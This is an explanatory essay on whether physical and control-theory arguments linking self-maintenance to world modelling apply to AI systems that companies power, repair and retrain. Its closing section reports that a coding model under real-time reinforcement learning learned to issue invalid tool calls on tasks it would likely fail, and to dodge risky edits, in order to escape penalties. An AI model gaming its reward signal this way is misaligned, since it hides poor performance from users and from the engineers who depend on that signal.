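# Do arguments from self-maintenance to modelling apply to AI systems that others maintain?

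## What it means for a system to maintain itself, and how AI systems are kept going

Several arguments in physics, control theory and theoretical biology conclude that a system that keeps itself going in a changing world must, in some sense, model that world. Organisms are the usual example. Trained AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit this pattern poorly. They appear to carry a great deal of information about the world, but companies power them, repair the machines they run on, retrain them and eventually retire them. Whether the arguments apply to such systems depends on what "keeping itself going" and "model" mean, and on what an AI system physically is, which is not obvious.

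### A starving bacterium and a file on a disk

A cell of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs energy to stay alive, even when it is not growing. Schink, Polk and colleagues filmed thousands of starving cells for *Survival dynamics of starving bacteria are determined by ion homeostasis* (2024). Salt ions constantly leak into a cell through its membrane, and the cell pumps them out again using ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. This pumping took the largest share of a starving cell's energy. When a cell lost control of its ions, the voltage across its membrane collapsed, water came in, the cell swelled, and on average two hours later it burst. After ten days without food, 0.1% of the population was still viable.

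The survivors live on what dead cells release, and this gives the death rate a simple form. Suppose that pumping costs κ per ion, that the membrane has leakiness P, that the concentration of ions differs by Δc between outside and inside, and that each dead cell yields an amount α of food. Supply then balances upkeep when

γ = κPΔc / α

where γ is the fraction of cells that die per unit of time. A leakier membrane means a larger bill and a faster death. Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020), in *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, had already found that cells which grew slowly before the food ran out needed less upkeep and died more slowly. In one series of cultures the death rates ran from 0.25 to 0.59 per day, so that half the cells were dead after somewhere between one and three days.

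A trained language model's weights, the numbers set by training, are stored in a file on a disk. Someone can unplug the disk for a month and find the same numbers on it afterwards. The file doesn't have to do anything to preserve them. Disks eventually fail, but the weights survive if someone has already copied them. Copying them is exact and takes few resources, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

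The contrast is slightly overstated, because some living things can also sit idle. Biselli and colleagues mention bacteria that form endospores, dormant capsules that can survive for thousands of years. Even a spore has a limited life, according to *The Unresolved Paradox of Viable Microorganisms in Ancient Halite*, because molecular damage builds up and isn't repaired until the spore germinates. A spore is probably the closest biological equivalent of a file on a disk, but the arguments from persistence to modelling are about cells that have to keep pumping.

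### Dissipation, self-maintenance and autopoiesis

Dissipation turns usable energy into waste heat. The pumped-out ions are a store of usable energy that the leak wastes, so the cell must use at least as much energy as the leak wastes to maintain the difference in concentration. The same holds for anything that stays away from equilibrium, the state in which no such differences remain. But dissipation alone is a weak condition, since a processor in a data centre dissipates a great deal of energy and does nothing to secure its supply.

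It also matters whether a system uses energy to create its order or to maintain it. Hintze applies several definitions of life to language models, including a thermodynamic one that goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, according to which life maintains its order by consuming free energy from its surroundings. He suggests that language models are not so different from organisms in this respect, since training turns electrical energy into the order of a trained model. Training does create order this way, but the weights then stay ordered without using more energy, whereas the bacterium's gradient disappears soon after the pumps stop.

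A system maintains itself when it continues to exist because of what it does, such as repairing itself, feeding or avoiding harm. Dissipation alone is not enough. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from the cybernetics of W. Ross Ashby to recent theories of biological autonomy, and draw from this history the requirement that an agent's own activity should contribute to its continued existence. The activity need only contribute, because no organism survives entirely by its own activity. Humans, as Hintze notes, cannot make all the amino acids they need, and viruses depend entirely on their host's metabolism. A system can therefore depend on its environment and still maintain itself.

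Several of the arguments need a stronger condition, that the system would cease to exist if its own activity stopped or went badly wrong. This report calls that condition the self-maintenance premise. A starving *E. coli* cell meets it, but a file of weights does not because it has no activity to stop. Writers in the enactive tradition, which explains mind through the activity of living bodies, call much the same condition precariousness. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) lists disembodied language agents among the artefacts that lack it.

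Autopoiesis is stronger still. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word in the early 1970s for a form of organisation in which a network of processes produces its own components and boundary. The standard example is the cell. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* describes how the membrane controls what passes in and out while metabolism makes the membrane's material, and how enzymes steer the cell's reactions while its genetic machinery makes new enzymes. Feedback alone does not make a system autopoietic. A heater and a thermostat influence each other, but neither builds or repairs the other.

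Hintze thinks that language models come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data used to train and run language models, although they do not build the boundary around themselves. This seems to overstate how close they come, because a model whose code helps to train its successor has helped to produce a different system, not to maintain its own weights and hardware.

It is also hard to say what stays the same when a system maintains itself. An organism continually replaces its material, so it cannot persist by keeping the same parts. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, examines the reply that the organisation persists, meaning the way the parts produce and sustain one another. With AI systems, we first have to specify which thing we are asking about, since one product name covers several things that begin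 and cease to exist under different conditions.

### What an AI system consists of

At the bottom of a language model is a very long list of weights, together with code that fixes how to combine them with an input. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. The model predicts the next word in a batch of text, a formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong the predictions were, and calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. In its simplest form the update is

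w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss, and η for the size of the step. The engineers repeat this over trillions of words or pieces of words. The loss in this formula depends on the text and on the predictions. Whether the model will still exist tomorrow does not enter into it.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains large language models. Thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) form a group that holds one copy of the model. In each training step, every group works through its own share of the text, the groups exchange and add up their gradients, and every processor then updates its part of the weights. A step normally takes about 20 seconds. From time to time the system saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume. The weights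 that a company later releases are, in effect, a late checkpoint.

To use the model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of such processors and runs them. Thousands of these running copies may exist at once, and in ordinary use they leave the weights unchanged. None of them is obviously the thing a user talks to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware serving it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers settles on the thread. The choice matters here because the candidates end in different ways. Weights are gone when someone deletes the last copy, a running copy stops when its process or power stops, and a thread ends when nobody continues it or the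 provider erases its record.

An agent program is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools, and stores notes between calls. OpenLife, built by Masumori and colleagues, is a clear example. Its language model is stateless, so nothing carries over between calls unless the program supplies it. A timer activates the agent, and the program feeds in text files that describe who the agent is and how it should act. The agent rewrites these files itself. If any part of today's AI systems helps to keep itself going, the agent program is the place to look for it. Even so, while six such agents ran for about twelve weeks, humans created their accounts, repaired failures, and implemented changes the agents had requested.

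The machines that AI systems run on break often. During a training run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware faults. They estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for such clusters, gives a similar estimate for network links alone. Even if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come within half an hour. Machines that serve finished models are also prone to failure. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor.

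Companies deal with hardware faults through software, spare parts and staff. At Meta, monitoring programs find most faulty servers and remove them, and standby processors can replace them. Other faults need people to investigate. Salpekar and colleagues report that when a processor returns wrong numbers without an error message, finding it can take from several hours to several days. In one case, engineers traced the problem to a bad server after 32 adjacent weights, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped to enormous values. The power comes from the grid or from generators, and the company pays for it.

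The hardware under an AI system does decay, though far more slowly, part for part, than cultures of starving bacteria. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the rate is about 0.2% a day, whereas even the slowest-dying culture lost more than a fifth of its cells daily. A large cluster fails every few minutes only because it has so many parts. A more important difference here is that people repair the hardware, and a technician will replace a dead server whether its weights encode a superb model or random noise, although the company may eventually stop paying to run a useless model.

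### Three senses of "model"

The word "model" in "language model" is only a name for the trained network. The arguments use the word in at least three other ways, so the name doesn't establish whether the network models anything in those senses.

In one sense, a model is a structure that mirrors another. Each state of the thing modelled corresponds to a state of the model, and the two change in step, though the model may be less detailed. A clockwork planetarium models the solar system in this sense. Roger Conant and Ashby used "model" this way in 1970, when they published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

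Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a different notion, which they describe as having a model rather than being one. An observer assigns to each internal state x of a system a set ψ(x) of conditions the environment might be in, interpreted as what the system "believes" possible. The assignment is valid only if these sets change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would. If the system in state x takes an action, receives a sensor reading and moves to state x′, then ψ(x′) must include every condition of the environment that is possible given the old belief, the action and the reading. It may include more, since a reasoner is allowed to forget. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, though the regularities that make such an interpretation possible are real.

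This condition is easy to meet. A doorstop has a single internal state, so an observer can satisfy the formal requirements by crediting it with one unchanging belief about the door. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial because it doesn't distinguish between states of the environment or provide any useful information about them. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

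From here on, a "world model" means internal structure from which someone can recover information about how the environment behaves, including the effects of actions. That information can be tested and may turn out to be false. A household thermostat with a bending metal strip shows how the three senses of "model" differ. The strip bends with the temperature, so it mirrors one feature of the room, and an observer can read its two positions as "too cold" and "warm enough". But nobody could work out from the strip how fast the room will cool if someone opens a window, so the thermostat has virtually no world model. A proof that every persisting system "has a model" may therefore show very little, depending on which sense of "model" it uses.

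### The question

The title question combines three questions. Do AI systems have world models? Are they under pressure to have them, in that a system without one would do worse and be changed or discarded? Does that pressure come from the need to stay in existence?

Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the other two. An engineer can type the rules of chess into a program, and the program then contains an accurate model of how the board responds to moves, though no pressure of any kind acted on it. Answering yes to the second question doesn't settle the third either. A training objective, the score that training adjusts the weights to improve, can penalise a network for mispredicting the world while the network's continued existence depends on something else, such as an electricity contract. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies equally to a device that regulates a room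 and an animal that regulates its own body. They raise the possibility of treating continued existence itself as the goal, as theories of autopoiesis would recommend, but the proof doesn't require it. A large part of the dispute is whether survival deserves that special place.

There are three positions on these questions. Some hold that the arguments already cover AI, because they require little more than a physical system that dissipates energy and persists in a changing environment, and a running AI system is one. Others hold that AI lacks what makes living things model their world. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that this is an organism's ability to manufacture itself, and so to have its own goals. A third group holds that the pressure to model comes from selection, and that selection for survival is only one kind. Wentworth set out this approach in *Selection Theorems* (2021),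 which groups machine-learning training with natural selection and economic profitability.

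## The physical and control-theory arguments from persistence to modelling

An animal that holds its body temperature steady is regulating itself, and control theorists have long studied what information a regulator needs about the thing it regulates. Their best-known answer is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. If the theorem held for everything that keeps itself within safe limits, survival would imply modelling.

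### Good regulators

Conant and Ashby considered a system whose state varies, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest such regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system, and by a model they meant only this mapping from states to responses.

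The title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates their result. If two responses work equally well in some state, a regulator that chooses between them at random does as well as any other, but its response no longer depends on the state alone. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex, so they showed only that some good regulators are models, as Virgo and colleagues point out. Their notion of "good" is also odd because it depends only on how little the outcome varies, so a heating controller that froze the room every time would score perfectly.

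Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, repeats the complaint about loose definitions and points to a stricter result, the internal model principle. In its classical form, which applies to linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, a controller must contain something that oscillates at the same pitch. That is a substantial model, but only of the disturbance, and perfect cancellation is a demanding condition. Nonlinear versions need further assumptions.

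Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. In their version, an agent and its environment interact deterministically in discrete steps. The agent's internal state x fixes its action. The environment, in state y, then moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading, and the agent moves to a new internal state in response. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. For a thermostat, G might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. For an animal, it might contain every pair in which its body temperature is safe, whatever the weather.

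The agent is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set R, meaning a non-empty set of pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can read beliefs off this set:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

In state x, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Whichever of those states the environment is in, the new pair after one step still lies in R, so the environment's new state is among those the agent now "believes" possible. The beliefs therefore change as a careful reasoner's would. Because R lies inside G, they also always imply that the goal is met. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set in another notation.

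A stored file shows that this kind of modelling can be trivial. Suppose a file of weights w sits on a disk and nothing ever alters it. Its possible states are all the contents the disk could have, it takes no action, and its next state is the same as its present one whatever happens around it. Let G contain every pair in which the contents are w. Then the set R of all pairs (w, y), for every possible y, is non-empty and lies inside G, and the file and its environment can never leave it. So the file is a perfect regulator of itself, and ψ(w) is the set of all possible states of the environment. The "belief" attributed to the file therefore rules out nothing about the environment, and it never changes.

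Real disks can burn, so R must exclude every state of the environment that leads to a fire, and the belief becomes "no fire is coming". This is still a single belief that never changes, so the model is trivial. It is also the same whatever the file contains.

The beliefs become informative when different states of the world require different actions. Imagine an animal whose food appears on the left one day and on the right the next, and which starves unless it goes to the correct side every day. No internal state can make it go both ways, so R cannot pair the same x with both "left" and "right". The animal therefore needs at least two internal states, though a simple internal clock that flips every day would be enough. The same reasoning applies whenever an agent must handle two situations and no single action is safe in both. It also applies when failure doesn't threaten the agent's survival.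 A delivery robot that must alternate between two doors needs two internal states even if its owner would repair and recharge it after any number of failures.

Some tasks require only a trivial model, so Virgo and colleagues don't endorse Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model.

Ruffini's own theorem gives a more quantitative result. It compares a record of what the world does when the regulator is working with a record of what it does when the regulator is off, and uses the length of the shortest program that could reproduce each record. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens that program. Assume also that, before seeing any record, short programs are more probable than long ones. Then the probability that a particular world W and regulator R produced the observed record is at most

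C · 2^(M − Δ)

where M is the amount of information, in bits, that W and R share, and C is a constant. If the regulator achieves a lot while sharing little with the world, that pair becomes an improbable explanation of the record. Here "model" means shared information, and the theorem ties it to what the regulator achieves. A stored file achieves nothing in this sense, since it has no output to switch off. Δ is then zero, and no conclusion about a model follows.

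### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the claim that any system which stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as inferring their state. The reasoning starts from existence instead of regulation, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents it as an answer to the question "if things exist, what must they do?"

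To be a distinct thing, a system needs a boundary. The principle uses a statistical one, which statisticians call a Markov blanket. It divides all the relevant variables into internal states μ, external states η and boundary states b. For a cell, these are roughly the chemistry inside, the world outside and the membrane. Anyone who knows the boundary states learns nothing further about the outside from the internal states:

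p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b)

To exist for a while, the system must also keep returning to certain characteristic states. A fish, for example, is usually in water. Friston and colleagues express this tendency to return as a steady state, in which the probability of each state stays constant over the period of interest. The "surprise" of a boundary state b is −ln p(b), a measure of improbability rather than a feeling. It is large for states in which such a system is rarely found.

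Variational free energy adds a second term to the surprise:

F = KL[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − ln p(b)

A theorist associates the system's internal state with q, a set of probabilities for the external states. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the actual probabilities given the boundary. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprise.

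Suppose a fish's skin is wet 99% of the time. The surprise of being wet is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, while the surprise of being dry is about 4.6. Suppose also that when the skin is wet, the water is deep 80% of the time and shallow 20% of the time. If the fish's internal state corresponds to even odds of deep and shallow water, the divergence is 0.22, and adding the surprise of being wet gives an F of 0.23. Changing the internal state to match the 80:20 odds reduces F to 0.01. A stranded fish can also reduce F by getting back into the water, which changes the boundary state. Proponents can therefore describe perception and action as two ways of reducing the same quantity.

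Variational free energy is not physical energy that a fish could burn or an electricity company could supply. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, stresses that its entropy term is the entropy of the probabilities q over external states, not the entropy of the internal states.

A system that persists at a steady state tends to drift towards its more probable states, so its average motion reduces surprise. Random disturbances also push it away from those states, and it may circulate among equally probable ones. Because the system has a boundary, each state of that boundary corresponds to a most likely internal state and to certain probabilities for what is outside. Da Costa defines that internal state as representing exactly those probabilities. This makes the divergence zero, so F equals surprise and a drift towards lower surprise is also a drift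 towards lower F. Statisticians reduce F when they do approximate Bayesian inference, so the system's motion looks like inference.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, give this a stronger reading. They write that if a system's model of its surroundings is bad, F is high and the system will probably move into states that are uncharacteristic of it, like a fish out of water, and so cease to be that kind of thing. The derivation doesn't seem to show that a system perishes without a good model, because in Da Costa's version the most likely internal state carries the right probabilities by definition. Da Costa also notes that the argument still works if the labels "inside" and "outside" are swapped, which would mean that the surroundings also infer the system.

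### Redescription or explanation

A natural objection is therefore that the principle only redescribes a system and doesn't explain why it lasts. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) uses a pebble to make this objection. A pebble has an inside, an outside and a surface, and it stays intact far longer than a fish. If the formalism fits both, inference in this sense cannot distinguish a living thing from a stone.

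Van Es and Kirchhoff quote an older answer from a 2007 paper by Friston and Klaas Stephan: a plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment and is far from equilibrium, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. This difference is real, but it comes from thermodynamics, not from the principle. Da Costa restricts the straightforward version of the principle to systems whose internal variables and active variables each outnumber their sensory variables. That might exclude the simplest objects, but the restriction concerns only the number of variables, not whether a system keeps itself going. Van Es and Kirchhoff propose adding the enactive idea of precariousness, which in effect brings in the self-maintenance premise from outside the principle.

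Another form of the objection is that Friston and his collaborators confuse the map with the territory. A scientist can describe a system's motion as inference, but it doesn't follow that the system infers anything. Ramstead and colleagues reply that they distinguish the scientist's model of the system from a second model, the statistical relation between the system's internal states and its surroundings, which exists whether or not anyone describes it. They accept that anything coupled to something else has a model of it in a "very trivial sense", and suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief".

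Friston and colleagues also accept that the principle is almost a tautology and, as mathematics, cannot be false. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to calculate the path of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. But if a researcher specifies a model for a particular animal, experiments could refute the resulting theory.

This defence works by giving up the stronger claim. The principle may be a useful framework, but on this account persistence alone guarantees only the trivial sort of model. Anything richer comes from the specific model a researcher proposes, and the evidence for that model has to come from the animal.

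It is also unclear how many systems meet the principle's conditions. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) gives a counterexample to the original central lemma and shows that different papers defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) replies by discussing which couplings between variables the argument allows and how exact inference differs from approximate inference.

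In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest systems that could show the relevant behaviour, which were linear and weakly coupled. Two of the principle's requirements held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and they demanded a symmetry between perception and action that organisms usually lack. Aguilera and colleagues also found that the descent on F described an average over many histories and gave no information about what a particular system would do next. They compare this with the statement that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do.

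More recent versions define the boundary over whole paths through time. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) traces many of the criticisms to earlier versions' static boundaries, which fit flames and organisms poorly because the material and edges of both keep moving. Allowing boundaries to move may well widen the principle's scope, but the resulting models would be just as trivial, and their triviality is the more serious problem for the argument from persistence.

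### Memory that does not predict

Real energy enters with Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*. They considered a system that a changing signal pushes around, such as a protein in a fluctuating chemical environment. At time t the signal has the value x_t and the system is in state s_t. The system's memory is the information that its state carries about the present signal, and its predictive power is the information that the same state carries about the next value:

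I_mem = I[s_t ; x_t]  and  I_pred = I[s_t ; x_{t+1}]

The result concerns dissipated work, the part of the work done on the system that nobody can ever recover. When the signal changes from one value to the next, the dissipated work is on average

W_diss = kT · (I_mem − I_pred)

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). After each change the system settles towards equilibrium, and this can dissipate more. Over a whole run, then, kT times the memory that doesn't predict is a lower bound on the dissipated work. Still and colleagues call this useless memory "nostalgia".

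The formula follows from the step in which the signal has changed but the system hasn't yet responded. The change in the signal does work on the system and alters its energy by the same amount. The system's usable free energy is its average energy minus kT times H[s | x], the uncertainty about its state that remains for someone who knows the signal. The old state is usually less correlated with the new signal than with the old one, so this uncertainty rises. The increase is exactly I_mem − I_pred, and the system loses kT times that amount of usable free energy.

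For example, suppose a signal has two equally common values and stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. A system that always records the present value has a memory of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its state also carries 0.37 nats about the next value, so it wastes at least 0.32 kT of energy per step. All 0.69 nats would be useless for prediction if each value were a fresh coin toss, while the system need not waste any energy if the signal never changed.

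The result holds for any kind of random signal and however far the signal drives the system from equilibrium, but it has several conditions. The system must start in equilibrium with surroundings at one constant temperature, and its next state must depend only on its present state and the present signal. The figures are averages over everything the system might do and all the signals it might receive. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) adds that the derivation relies on the system losing free energy as it settles. The most restrictive condition here is that the system must not influence the signal. A bacterium that swims towards food changes the concentrations it will meet next, so the result in this form suits a molecular sensor better than a whole organism.

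Even where it applies, the bound doesn't require a system to predict. A system with no memory has no useless memory, so it satisfies the bound. Similarly, *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that the dissipated work vanishes when the environment changes so slowly that the system remains at equilibrium throughout. Still and colleagues therefore conclude only that a system has to predict if it keeps some memory and operates at maximal efficiency.

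Organisms give some reason to accept both, since they need memory to respond to their surroundings and saving energy can help them reproduce. Still and colleagues point to molecular machines such as the F1-ATPase, a rotary enzyme, that work at close to 100% efficiency. But energy isn't all that matters to an organism, and they also mention robustness and sensitivity. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) tries to derive the drive towards efficiency from the second law of thermodynamics. If that argument works, it supplies a premise that the bound lacks.

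At room temperature kT is about 0.025 electronvolts, a twentieth of what a molecular motor gets from one molecule of ATP. That much energy matters to a protein, though it is far less than real computer circuits waste for other reasons. Whatever drives the system supplies the work, and the formula is the same if the energy comes from an outside party.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's persistence depends on the information it has about its surroundings. They don't try to prove that a persisting system must have such information.

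The test begins with a collection of systems in their environments. The experimenter breaks the match between them, for example by moving each system to an environment drawn at random from the same collection. In symbols, this replaces the joint probabilities p(x₀, y₀) with the product p(x₀) · p(y₀). The scrambled and unscrambled versions then run for some period τ, and the experimenter compares how viable the systems are at the end:

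ΔV = V(unscrambled) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's states. The atoms of a bacterium can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, very few of which make a living bacterium, so if its state could be almost anything, it is almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. They also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could change from one into the other without loss of viability.

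Their examples show that persistence often requires no information. A rock moved to a different field is as intact after a year as one left alone. A hurricane is far from equilibrium and consumes a great deal of energy, but it would survive the next hour equally well over any similar stretch of warm ocean. But birds that have hidden food for the winter die more often if they are moved to an unfamiliar forest, because their memories of the hiding places are useless there.

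The method can also separate useful information from the rest. In a simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly where, which takes 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat any food within one place of itself, so scrambling its information about which of the three middle places holds the food doesn't harm it. That leaves 1.37 bits that matter for its survival. Information can also be harmful. An agent that moves away from food does better once the experimenter scrambles what it knows.

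Acquiring information may take far less energy than the information helps a system obtain. Acquiring one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, while knowing which of two places holds a hamburger can yield an extra half a million joules on average. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that this work may come from the environment, or from an outside agent who arranged the match between system and environment in advance, rather than from the system itself.

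This has a strange consequence for things that others look after. If a museum curator keeps fragile objects in climate-controlled cases and sturdy ones on open shelves, scrambling the arrangement would make some of the fragile objects crumble. The match between object and case therefore counts as information that contributes to viability, even though the curator did all the work.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the test avoids this result. It leaves the starting arrangement alone and scrambles what flows from the surroundings into the system at each step. This doesn't affect the museum objects, but a bacterium that steers by chemical signals can no longer find its food. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied this version to a simulated forager by degrading its sense of the direction of a resource. Some of the correlation between forager and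 environment could be removed without reducing viability, so the sensor was supplying more information than the forager needed to survive.

A scientist still has to choose the system, the period and the measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that viability is less arbitrary than other goals because an agent almost always has to exist to achieve anything else. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the agent must secure its own existence. The test also doesn't show whether the system has an internal model. A bird's memory of its hiding places is useful information about the forest, but it need not be a world model.

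These results depend little on the premise that the system maintains itself. That premise matters mainly for the stronger conclusion that a system must model its world or cease to exist, which also requires the world to vary in ways that call for different responses. The table lists what each argument requires.

| Argument | Does it need the self-maintenance premise? | Who must pay the energy cost? | Must the world vary? | How rich a model follows? |
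|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem (2025 version) | No. The goal can be survival or anything else | No one in particular, since energy plays no part in the proof | Not for the theorem. An informative model follows only if different situations call for different actions | Beliefs that an observer can assign to the system, possibly a single belief that never changes |
| Free energy principle | No. The system must persist, but something else may keep it going | No one in particular, since F is not physical energy | Not for the formalism, but constant surroundings leave nothing to infer | Whatever the internal states reflect about the surroundings, which may be trivial |
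| Bound on dissipated work | No. Pressure to predict arises only if the system needs memory and waste has consequences | Whoever or whatever drives the system | Yes. Remembering a constant signal wastes nothing | Enough to make the retained memory predictive, or nothing if there is no memory |
| Viability test | Not for a match that existed at the start. Yes for information that the system gathers and uses to survive | The system, its environment or an outside agent | Yes. If only one situation is possible, there is nothing to know | The information that affects survival over the chosen period, which need not amount to a world model |

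## The view that the arguments already cover AI systems

Most of these results don't require a system to maintain itself, so they arguably apply to AI systems as they are. The case is easiest to make with the free energy principle, whose conditions include a boundary, a steady state and surroundings, but not life. A processor has a casing and a limited number of connections to everything else, and it stays within a narrow range of temperatures and voltages while its inputs keep changing. If a fish can be described under the principle as inferring the state of its surroundings, it seems arbitrary not to describe the processor, or the language model running on it, in the same way.

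Some supporters of the principle group natural and artificial systems together. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) treats error minimisation as an organising principle of both natural and artificial cognition, and groups language-model agents that have memory and tools with the agents of Friston's theory. But the most detailed version of the view is specifically about language models, and it relies on more than their being distinct from their surroundings.

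### Language models as active inference agents

Active inference is the part of Friston's theory that treats action, like perception, as a way of reducing free energy. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a person whose hand is empty but whose brain predicts that it will soon be holding a cup of tea. The brain can correct the prediction, which is perception, or the person can pick up the cup and make the prediction true, which is action. Kulveit says that neuroscientists mostly accept the predictive account of perception, but that the claim that the same machinery produces action is more controversial.

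Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply this scheme to language models. Training text serves as sensory input, and training as perception, because each update reduces the error in the model's predictions. They compare this odd kind of perception to hearing nothing but human conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year, setting and group of speakers. Such a listener could hardly tell current affairs from a fantasy tale, which may explain some of the falsehoods that models present as fact. But language reflects the world, so predicting the conversations well would require some model of what they are about.

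A model's outputs serve as its actions. People publish its text on web pages, carry out plans it writes and pick up ideas from it, and other software acts on its outputs. Kulveit and colleagues count these outputs among the active states of the Markov blanket. They respond to the objection that a language model has no body by arguing that a system can interact physically with the world without a tangible body.

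The AI models that Kulveit and colleagues discuss lack most of the feedback from action to perception. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. At the time of the paper, companies trained a new generation of models about once a year, and the effects of the previous generation's outputs mostly didn't reach the new training data.

The gap is smaller within a conversation, since each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Filan asks why this doesn't already close the loop. Kulveit replies that it partly does, but compares it to a short-term memory that is never stored. The model's deeper assumptions about cause and effect come from pretraining, the long first stage in which it predicts existing text and never acts.

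This account was partly a reply to Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, who had argued that organisms learn through purposeful action and so acquire a sense that things matter, which generative AI lacks. Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is one of degree, and that a tighter loop may remove most of it. They expected developers to tighten it for commercial reasons, and listed three ways this could happen, from the loosest to the tightest:

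1. People publish a model's outputs on the internet, and the next generation trains on them.
2. Developers use records of conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
3. Developers let the model learn continuously, so that its outputs and users' responses directly update its weights.

When a new model trains on the effects of an old one, one model has acted and another perceives the result. Kulveit and colleagues count this as one agent acting and perceiving by treating the lineage, such as the series of GPT models, as the agent, an idea Leventov had developed earlier. They require successive models to be similar and capable enough to "self-identify" with one another. The internet then serves as the lineage's memory, because it holds reports of what earlier models did. The idea also answers an objection raised against Hintze above, that a model that helps train its successor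 has only helped produce a different system. If the lineage is the system, the successor is a later state of that same system.

One early sign of this slow loop, according to Kulveit, is that models from other companies often call themselves ChatGPT because they trained on so much text about it. This shows that one model's outputs and reputation reach other models' training data. But these models are identifying with a lineage other than their own, so the example is poor evidence that lineages recognise themselves.

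### How far the loops have closed

Agents have since become able to use the results of their actions within a task. A coding agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else. An agent can also carry results over to later tasks by writing notes, as the OpenLife agents did. The model's weights usually stay the same throughout. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual language model as a static artefact that gains nothing from its interactions after release. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning after deployment, observes that systems trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once they are in use.

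The clearest exception is Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it if it is not significantly worse. In a comparison run on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

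This loop completes the second of the three routes and comes close to completing the third. It also shaped the model in ways nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so invalid requests carried no penalty. Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both behaviours and changed the training.

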